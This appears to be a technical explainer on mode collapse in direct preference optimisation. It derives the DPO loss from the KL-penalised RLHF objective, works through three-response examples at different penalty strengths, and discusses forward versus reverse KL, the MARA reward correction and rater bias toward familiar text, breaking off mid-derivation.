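# Mode collapse in direct preference optimisation: why training on comparisons can concentrate probability on one response

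## Preference training and the reward implied by a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on human comparisons. People read a prompt and two responses and say which response they prefer. Training then raises the model's probability of giving the preferred response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and OLMo among the large projects that adopted DPO.

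Mode collapse occurs when a model puts nearly all of its probability for a prompt on one response, or on one narrow kind of response. Suppose someone asks a model to name a grey cat. Of every 100 people who compare "Ash" with "Smoke", 52 pick "Ash", and hardly anyone likes "Gregory". A model that reflected those tastes would suggest "Ash" and "Smoke" about equally often and "Gregory" almost never. A collapsed model suggests "Ash" every time, although nearly half of the people prefer "Smoke".

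*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case with the same structure to describe training that only maximises a reward. The response that people like very slightly more gets probability one, while the close runner-up and the bad response both get probability zero. It is less obvious whether DPO does the same, because its derivation starts from an objective with a penalty meant partly to prevent this.

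Concentration is sometimes acceptable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should have learned about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. When a question has one right answer, always giving that answer is fine. Concentration is a concern for prompts like the cat's name, where several responses are good and people are divided or indifferent.

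### Policies, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. They write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

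$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The product is tiny for any response longer than a few words, which is one reason to work with ratios and logarithms. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability that one response loses goes to other responses.

The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training. It has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on examples of good responses. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for one dataset, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred responses.

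Each item of comparison data contains a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The dataset just mentioned, which the AI company Anthropic released, has 170,000 dialogues. Each ends in two responses from a language model, with a label marking the one a person preferred.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference rate $p^*(y_1\succ y_2)$ as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Nobody observes this rate directly. Each label is a single yes-or-no draw with this probability.

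People can often disagree about which response is better. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries of forum posts, two people looking at the same pair agreed 65% of the time in one comparison of methods and 87% of the time in another, where one method was plainly worse. If every pair in the first comparison had split people in the same proportion, 65% agreement would mean that about 77% of people preferred one summary and 23% preferred the other.

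The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such rates into scores. It assumes that each response has a reward $r$ and that the preference rate depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The formulas from here on omit the prompt, since each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Solving the equation for the reward difference gives the logarithm of the odds that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$. A 52 to 48 split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.08, and a two-to-one split to a difference of 0.69. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the choice probabilities.

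This assumption is strong because no set of rewards can reproduce a cycle in which most people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The model also gives a near-tie the same small difference in reward whether everyone is indifferent or two camps hold strong and opposite views. This second limitation matters quite a bit for the study of collapse, since dropping one of the two responses does more harm in a divided population than in an indifferent one.

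### RLHF and the KL penalty

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model openly. After supervised fine-tuning, engineers sample pairs of responses, collect labels and fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ over the data. They then train the policy, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to maximise

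$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, a cost on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

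The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The number $\beta>0$ is the penalty strength. If the reference policy gave three cat names equally often, a policy that always answered with one of them, "Ash", would have a divergence of $\log 3$, about 1.1, so the penalty for putting all the probability on one response is finite.

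Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text. The penalty also maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. The objective from which DPO is derived was therefore justified partly as a protection against mode collapse. The penalty doesn't always seem to be enough, since Liu and colleagues still list mode collapse, along with the exploitation of flaws in the reward, among the problems of RLHF's reinforcement learning phase.

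### From the penalised optimum to the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Dividing $J$ by $\beta$ and folding the reward into the logarithm gives

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its own total, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, repairs that and defines a policy

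$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

We can write the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ as $J(\pi)/\beta=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\log Z$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, maximising $J$ means minimising the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

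This result is older than DPO, and on its own it is of little practical use. Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every response the model could possibly give. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The unknown $Z$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other makes the two copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel:

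$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

People's preference rates now stand in terms of two policies and no separate reward. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, just as RLHF fits its reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

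$\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ is called the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Any policy that gives every response some probability is the penalised optimum for its own implicit reward, which is what the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", means. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing rewards in this form loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, then for any reward there is exactly one implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, and these constants affect neither the preference rates nor the optimal policy.

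Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. They also have the same optimum when preferences don't fit it, as long as some finite set of rewards minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. This condition excludes data for which the loss keeps falling as a reward goes to infinity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO with true preference rates is a convex problem with a single solution when the sampling of pairs and the reference policy both give every response some probability.

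All of this applies to an unrestricted policy trained to completion. In practice, practitioners stop training early and add restraints such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Hu and colleagues note that such measures can obscure the link to RLHF.

### The margin

The DPO loss looks simpler once its four probabilities are gathered into one number. The margin of a pair is the log of the odds between preferred and rejected response under the trained policy, minus the same log odds under the reference policy:

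$$m=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which falls as the margin $m$ rises. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, regardless of which response people preferred. The penalty strength $\beta$ appears only as the factor that multiplies the margin. Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation.

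As Hu and colleagues stress, the loss depends on the trained policy only through the margin. For example, the reference policy might give each response in a pair a probability of 10%. One trained policy raises the preferred response to 20% and leaves the rejected one at 10%. Another cuts the preferred response to 2% and the rejected one to 1%, and gives the remaining 97% to other responses. Both policies have a margin of $\log 2$ and therefore the same loss on this pair, although the second rarely produces either response.

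RLHF would penalise those two policies differently. Its penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so it would be large if the 97% had gone to text that the reference policy rarely produced. The DPO loss has no such average and uses only the reference policy's probabilities for the two responses in each pair. Any restraint on the rest of the distribution has to come from elsewhere, such as comparisons that cover the other responses, or the way that changing a network's parameters to fit one response also changes the probabilities of others.

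Several related losses have the same property. Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target, but it is still a function of the same margin. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) treats DPO, IPO and two other methods as instances of one general preference loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a family of losses that allows any convex function of the DPO reward difference. SLiC-HF, in the form Liu and colleagues give, is an exception because it adds a term for the probability of one good response on its own.

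### True rates and single labels

Theorems about DPO can concern either of two losses, and a result about one may fail for the other. The population loss uses the true preference rate. For a pair in which a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, and with $m$ as the margin of the first over the second, it is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The first term falls as the margin grows, and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m)=p$, so the implicit rewards reproduce the true rate, which is 52% for "Ash" against "Smoke".

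The sample loss uses the collected labels, so with one label per pair, $p$ is in effect either 1 or 0. If the one person who compared the two cat names picked "Ash", the data look as though everyone would, and the loss lacks the term that grows with the margin. Hu and colleagues note that some public preference datasets have this form, and Fisch and colleagues expect one label per pair, or at most a few, in many practical situations.

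The sample loss may not be all that matters, because a network shares its parameters across prompts. Labels on many similar pairs may therefore partly substitute for many labels on one pair, and the model may then learn something like the rate at which labellers prefer one response to the other. How well it does so is an empirical question. Analyses of the sample loss often assume no such sharing. Fisch and colleagues, for example, give each response its own parameter and let no response appear in two pairs.

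### A three-response example

A small example makes the mechanisms easier to compare. Hu and colleagues, adapting a set-up from Azar and colleagues, consider a single prompt with three possible responses, here $a$, $b$ and $c$, and choose people's preferences so that the preference-proportional policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A preference-proportional policy (Hu and colleagues say "BT-optimal") is one under which the odds between two responses equal the odds with which people prefer one to the other:

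$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2)}$$

The three probabilities therefore fix every preference rate and every reward difference.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Odds | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ against $b$ | 66.7% | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| $b$ against $c$ | 75.0% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| $a$ against $c$ | 85.7% | 6 to 1 | 1.79 |

Hu and colleagues used a reference policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in their runs. A uniform reference policy, which gives each response a probability of one third, makes the arithmetic shorter. The reference odds between any two responses are then one, so their logarithm is zero and the margin is the log odds under the trained policy.

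The preference-proportional policy can serve as a yardstick because it is the only policy whose odds match people's, and it still sometimes gives $b$, which a third of people prefer to $a$. But the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose between two responses. It doesn't require a model to answer in the same proportions, and for some prompts doing so would be a bad idea.

This target also depends on how many poor responses exist. If sixty responses were each as unpopular as $c$, the preference-proportional policy would give them 87% of the probability in total and leave $a$ with under 9%. Any question has far more than sixty poor responses. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are therefore a reasonable target for a few plausible candidates, but much less so for all possible strings, where something like the reference policy has to keep poor responses rare.

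### Three outcomes that papers call collapse

The literature uses "collapse" and "degenerate" for at least three different results of training, and they call for different evidence.

One is the policy that gives the preferred response $a$ probability one and $b$ and $c$ probability zero. Hu and colleagues call this one-response policy a degenerate solution. Azar and colleagues saw DPO produce it in small simulations with three responses and one label per pair. Anyone with access to a model can look for it by sampling many responses to the same prompt.

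Fisch and colleagues also use "degenerate" for a policy whose probability moves to responses outside the training pairs. For example, a fourth response, $d$, might appear in no comparison, while the trained policy gives $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ probabilities of 0.006, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.99. The odds among $a$, $b$ and $c$ still match people's preferences exactly, but the model nearly always answers $d$, which nobody has judged. Repeated sampling would show this concentration, but finding its origin requires tracking the probabilities of the preferred training responses, which here have fallen almost to zero.

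The remaining sense concerns style. A model may never repeat itself word for word and still answer every request for advice with the same opening compliment, the same structure and the same recommendation. No single string has a high probability, so the narrowing would not show up in the loss on the pairs or in a count of exact repeats. Measuring it requires some judgement about which differences between responses matter. The theory of DPO is less useful here because it treats responses as separate items, with no notion of similarity between them.

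Hu and colleagues study collapse in close to this sense. They sample 25 responses per prompt from trained models and find more shared wording among DPO's responses than among those of their own method. They report no score for the model before preference training, so the comparison can't establish that DPO made the model's responses less varied.

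## Concentration required by the training objective

The optimal policy for DPO and RLHF can put nearly all its probability on one response, so mode collapse can occur even with perfect data and exact optimisation. Under the KL-penalised objective, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. At common values of $\beta$, a modest difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability. DPO and RLHF share this optimum when people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

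### Preferences raised to the power 1/β

The Bradley–Terry model makes $e^{r(y)}$ proportional to the probability that the preference-proportional policy gives to $y$. With $\pi_{\text{BT}}$ as the symbol for that policy, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{BT}}(y)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference policy is uniform, the first factor is the same for every response and drops out, leaving the preference-proportional policy raised to the power $1/\beta$ and rescaled to sum to one. The three responses have preference-proportional probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $\beta=0.5$ the power is 2, so these become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46. Response $a$ therefore has probability 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78.

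| $\beta$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00000002 |

At $\beta=1$ the optimum reproduces people's odds. Larger values move it closer to the reference policy, and smaller values exaggerate the odds. This value is special only because the Bradley–Terry model measures reward in log odds. In RLHF, doubling both $\beta$ and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so $\beta$ means little unless one also knows the scale of the reward.

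For any two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, the optimal policy's odds of giving one rather than the other are the odds that people prefer it, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If people prefer one response 60 to 40, their odds are 1.5, and with $\beta=0.1$ the policy's odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. With $\beta=0.05$, which Hu and colleagues used for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the policy's odds are about 3,300 to 1.

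When people are almost evenly split between two responses, both can keep a sizeable share of the probability. People prefer the cat name "Ash" to "Smoke" by 52 to 48, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimum still gives "Smoke" 31% of their joint probability. For the odds to reach 99 to 1 at that $\beta$, about 61% of people must prefer one response. The required majority is 91% at $\beta=0.5$ and just over 51% at $\beta=0.01$. As a rough rule, a response keeps a substantial share when its reward is within about $\beta$ of the highest reward.

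*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this reading, setting $\beta=0.1$ amounts to counting people's preferences ten times, as if ten independent observations had each favoured the same response by 1.5 to 1.

### Why the KL penalty allows it

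The optimum can be this concentrated, even though the penalty was partly intended to keep responses varied, because at small $\beta$ the extra penalty for concentration can be smaller than the reward lost by varying responses. In the three-response example, if the reward of $a$ is zero, $b$ has a reward of −0.69 and $c$ of −1.79. A policy that always answers $a$ loses no reward, and its divergence from the uniform reference policy is $\log 3$, which gives a penalty of 0.11 at $\beta=0.1$. The preference-proportional policy has a penalty of only 0.02, but it loses 0.39 in average reward by sometimes answering $b$ or $c$. Its average reward minus the penalty is therefore −0.41, against −0.11 for the one-response policy. At $\beta=1$ the order reverses, with −0.59 for the preference-proportional policy and −1.10 for the one-response policy.

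The penalty prevents exact collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models (2025)* proves that when the reference policy gives every action some probability, the penalised optimum also does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The theorem is correct, but some of these probabilities can be too small to matter in practice. In the example at $\beta=0.1$, the optimum gives $c$ about once in 60 million responses and $b$ about once in a thousand. A user who asked a few dozen times would probably see only $a$.

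A small $\beta$ is still useful because it suppresses poor responses. In the earlier case of sixty responses as unpopular as $c$, the preference-proportional policy gave them 87% of the probability together. With a uniform reference policy, they still get 57% at $\beta=0.5$, but only about one part in a million at $\beta=0.1$. However, the exponent that suppresses these responses also suppresses $b$. A larger $\beta$ would do less harm if the reference policy already gave poor responses very little probability, which would ease this conflict.

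### The limit as the penalty weakens

Hu and colleagues studied how a family of losses behaves as $\beta$ approaches zero. They start from two criteria for how the penalty strength $\beta$ should work. Under the strong interpolation criterion, the minimiser of the loss tends to the preference-proportional policy at the low end of the range of $\beta$, tends to the reference policy at the high end, and moves between the two in the middle. The weak criterion differs only at the low end, where the minimiser tends to the one-response policy that always gives the most preferred response.

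They prove that DPO meets the weak criterion and fails the strong one. The proof assumes that training pairs come from the reference policy, that labels follow the true preference rates, and that no rate is exactly 0 or 1. The last assumption fails in data with one label per pair. Under these assumptions, rewards are finite. As $\beta$ falls, $e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$ grows without bound whenever $y_1$ has the higher reward, so the probability of the highest-reward response approaches 1.

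IPO reaches the same limit more slowly. Its loss corresponds to a penalised objective with a different reward, the average share of people who prefer a response to one drawn from the reference policy. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the proof for IPO doesn't need the condition on preference rates. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy, the IPO rewards are 0.67, 0.53 and 0.30. At $\beta=0.1$, the IPO optimum gives $a$ a probability of 0.80 and $b$ 0.18, which is far from collapse. At $\beta=0.02$, the probability of $a$ exceeds 0.999. The same $\beta$ therefore restrains the two methods to quite different degrees, so comparing DPO and IPO at equal $\beta$ would be misleading.

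Hu and colleagues' most general result is that no loss in a broad family can meet the strong criterion. The family consists of losses of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\psi\left(\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right]-\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right],\,\beta\right)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is any increasing function and $\psi$ is any differentiable quasi-convex function of the difference, meaning that it has a single valley. With $\mu$ as the logarithm the difference is the margin, and particular choices of $\psi$ then give DPO and IPO. The family also includes f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty with other measures of divergence.

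The proof is short. Suppose the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of $B(\beta)$. The trained policy's odds are then

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}=e^{B(\beta)}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

If $B(\beta)$ approaches a finite number as $\beta$ falls, the resulting odds still depend on the reference policy's odds, so they can't match people's odds for every reference policy. If $B(\beta)$ grows without limit, the reference policy no longer matters, but the odds become infinite and one response gets all the probability. Hu and colleagues write the argument with $\mu$ as the logarithm. For f-DPO, a simulation with one other divergence supports the same conclusion.

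The theorem is consistent with the table above, where DPO at $\beta=1$ gives exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the theorem is about a limit and requires that limit to be the same for every reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, setting $\beta=1+s$ and letting $s$ fall to zero would bring DPO to the preference-proportional policy. With the reference policy that Hu and colleagues used in their runs (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), DPO at $\beta=1$ gives 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05 instead. DPO can recover people's odds exactly at some value of $\beta$ only if the reference policy is proportional to a power of the preference-proportional policy, which would be true of a real language model only by accident.

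DPO concentrates probability even when the reference policy already matches people's preferences. Its optimum is then the preference-proportional policy raised to the power $1+1/\beta$, so at $\beta=1$ training takes $a$ from 0.6 to 0.78, and at $\beta=0.1$ it raises the odds of $a$ over $b$ from 2 to 1 to 2,048 to 1. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for their whole family. They consider two prompts, each with a single pair of responses and the same preference rate. The reference policy is ideal on the first prompt and poor on the second. The loss-minimising margin depends only on the preference rate, so it is the same for both prompts. Any setting that improves the policy on the second prompt must therefore move it away from the ideal on the first.

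Their simulations agree with the limit. They fitted a three-parameter policy to comparisons generated from the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 preferences. With $\beta=0.00001$, DPO, IPO and f-DPO all ended at the one-response policy, and with $\beta=100$ the policies stayed at the reference. The low value is ten thousand times smaller than DPO's usual 0.1, so the runs confirm the limit but don't establish what happens at ordinary settings. The exact formula is better evidence for those settings, and at $\beta=0.1$ it already gives $a$ a probability above 0.999.

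Hu and colleagues use these results to argue for replacement losses outside the family. Their argument holds only if the preference-proportional policy is the right target, which they acknowledge may depend on the application.

### Reverse and forward KL

A common explanation of collapse is the direction of the KL divergence in the training objective. The reverse divergence from a policy $\pi$ to a target $q$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, is large when the policy gives responses that the target rarely gives. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, is large when the policy omits responses that the target gives often. On this account, minimising the reverse form makes a policy settle on one peak of the target ("mode seeking"), while minimising the forward form makes it cover all of them. RLHF uses the reverse form, so switching to the forward form should reduce collapse if the explanation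 is right.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this account misidentifies the source of the problem. The textbook picture comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks. Minimising the reverse divergence then places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence spreads it over both. If the distribution is flexible enough to match both peaks, minimising either divergence reproduces the target exactly. A language model is much closer to this flexible case, so the shape of the target matters more than the choice of divergence.

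With the reverse KL penalty used in RLHF, the target distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward. If the target has one dominant peak, a policy that matches it exactly has one too. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two responses with equal reference probabilities and a reward difference of 0.1. At $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, the target makes the higher-reward response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

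Putting a forward divergence in the penalty changes the target to a different shape. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training on this objective does not minimise a forward divergence to any fixed target, so nobody can simply assume that it covers every peak. In their simulations, both penalties gave several peaks at some values of $\beta$ and a single peak at others.

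The direction of the penalty still affects how quickly the policy concentrates as $\beta$ falls. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.1$, the forward penalty gives $a$ a probability of 0.94, $b$ 0.05 and $c$ 0.02, whereas the reverse penalty gives $a$ 0.999. At $\beta=0.01$, the forward penalty gives $a$ 0.993. As $\beta$ falls, the odds of $a$ over $b$ grow roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$ under the forward penalty and exponentially in $1/\beta$ under the reverse penalty. Both penalties eventually concentrate the policy on one response, but at a moderate $\beta$ they produce quite different policies.

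Some later work still treats the choice of divergence as central. *The Choice of Divergence (2026)* calls it a neglected key to preventing the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse (2026)* attributes collapse to the reverse divergence and proposes minimising the forward divergence to the target instead. Because the samples from the target that this requires are unavailable, the method draws a group of responses from the current policy, uses their rewards to build a target distribution over the group, and adds a loss that pulls the policy towards that distribution.

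GX-Chen and colleagues' argument applies here too. If the target gives one response nearly all the probability, a policy that minimises the forward divergence to it will do the same. The choice of divergence could matter more when training stops short of the optimum, as it usually does. A policy trained on its own samples gets no signal about a good response that it has stopped giving, whereas a loss that covered the whole target would keep some probability on that response. But *Beyond Mode Collapse* draws its groups from the current policy, so they won't include a response that the policy never gives.

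### Responses with equal rewards

When two responses have exactly the same reward, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the same for both and cancels from their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

When two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum does not depend on the penalty strength $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same is true under the forward penalty. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every incorrect answer 0. If the reference policy gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, and lowering $\beta$ does not change the ratio.

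The objective preserves an existing imbalance among correct answers rather than creating concentration. If the reference policy is varied, the optimum over equally good responses is just as varied. Equal rewards therefore explain why training fails to recover rare solutions, but not why a model would lose variety it had before.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which of the two has more influence. The optimum gives two responses the same probability when

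$$R(y_2)-R(y_1)=\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a familiar response had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, while a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at $\beta=0.132$. Consistent with this, the trained policy favoured the familiar response at $\beta=0.15$ and the rarer one at $\beta=0.10$. Someone could in principle tune $\beta$ to balance two good responses, but usually no single value will balance many.

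### MARA, a correction to the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that this equality holds for every good response at once. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It requires a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good and an anchor $z$, which is the good response that the reference policy gives most often. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are. Every response at or above it gets the new reward

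$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The optimal policy's probability for a response $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\beta}$. For every good response, substituting the new reward gives the same value, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$. The optimal policy therefore gives all good responses equal probability, however rare some were under the reference policy. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor $z$ from each batch of sampled responses, and the threshold is either a fixed number or a high percentile of the batch's rewards.

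MARA's target differs from the preference-proportional policy. If the threshold admits $a$ and $b$ but not $c$, the corrected optimum gives $a$ and $b$ equal shares even though people prefer $a$ to $b$ two to one. This seems fine for cat names, but the choice of threshold matters a great deal for a prompt where one response is clearly better. The correction also gives its largest bonus to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, where a learned reward model is least reliable. If the reward model wrongly scored one of these responses above the threshold, the correction would make that response more likely.

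In their first test with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 in a given format, with a reward of 1 for either number. They tried the ordinary KL penalty at several strengths and with several random seeds, and all but one run ended up giving a single number. Most of these runs gave only 1s, the number the reference policy favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers nearly equally often while still learning the format.

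The result supports MARA but does not fully fit the theory of the target. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the exact optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. Unless the reference policy already gave almost nothing but 1s, a run that loses one number completely is more concentrated than the optimum, and something in the training process, such as noise from a limited number of samples, must have added to the concentration. MARA may help partly by counteracting this effect, since its bonus rises whenever the policy gives a rare good answer.

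The second test used open-ended chat requests and a learned reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with MARA and with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. They measured reward under a second model not used in training, how similar the responses were in meaning, and the number of distinct kinds of response per prompt.

| Method | Reward from the second model | Diversity of meaning | Distinct kinds of response |
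|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward, 0.01 for diversity of meaning and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds. With the forward penalty, MARA's gain over RLOO in distinct kinds is about twice its standard error. With the reverse penalty, the gain could easily be noise. No version of MARA recovered the diversity of meaning that the model had before training. GRPO and RLOO barely lowered the number of distinct kinds, so there was little collapse to reverse on that measure.

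In drug design, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for generating molecules. Across two tasks and two quality thresholds, the average number of unique high-scoring molecules rose by 4% to 12%. The number of structurally different groups hardly changed, though on one task it fell from 67 to 59. So MARA found more good molecules but did not spread them over a wider range of structures, as one would expect from a method with no measure of similarity.

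The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), describes the usual target as concentrated on a single high-reward region. For long text, "region" is more accurate than "response" because thousands of paraphrases may have nearly the same reward, and the optimum spreads probability over all of them.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

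Equal rewards leave the reference policy's odds unchanged only if raters really score equally good responses equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as the sum of a response's true quality and a bonus for text that a language model finds likely:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

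Their version also has a noise term. Putting this reward into the penalised optimum gives

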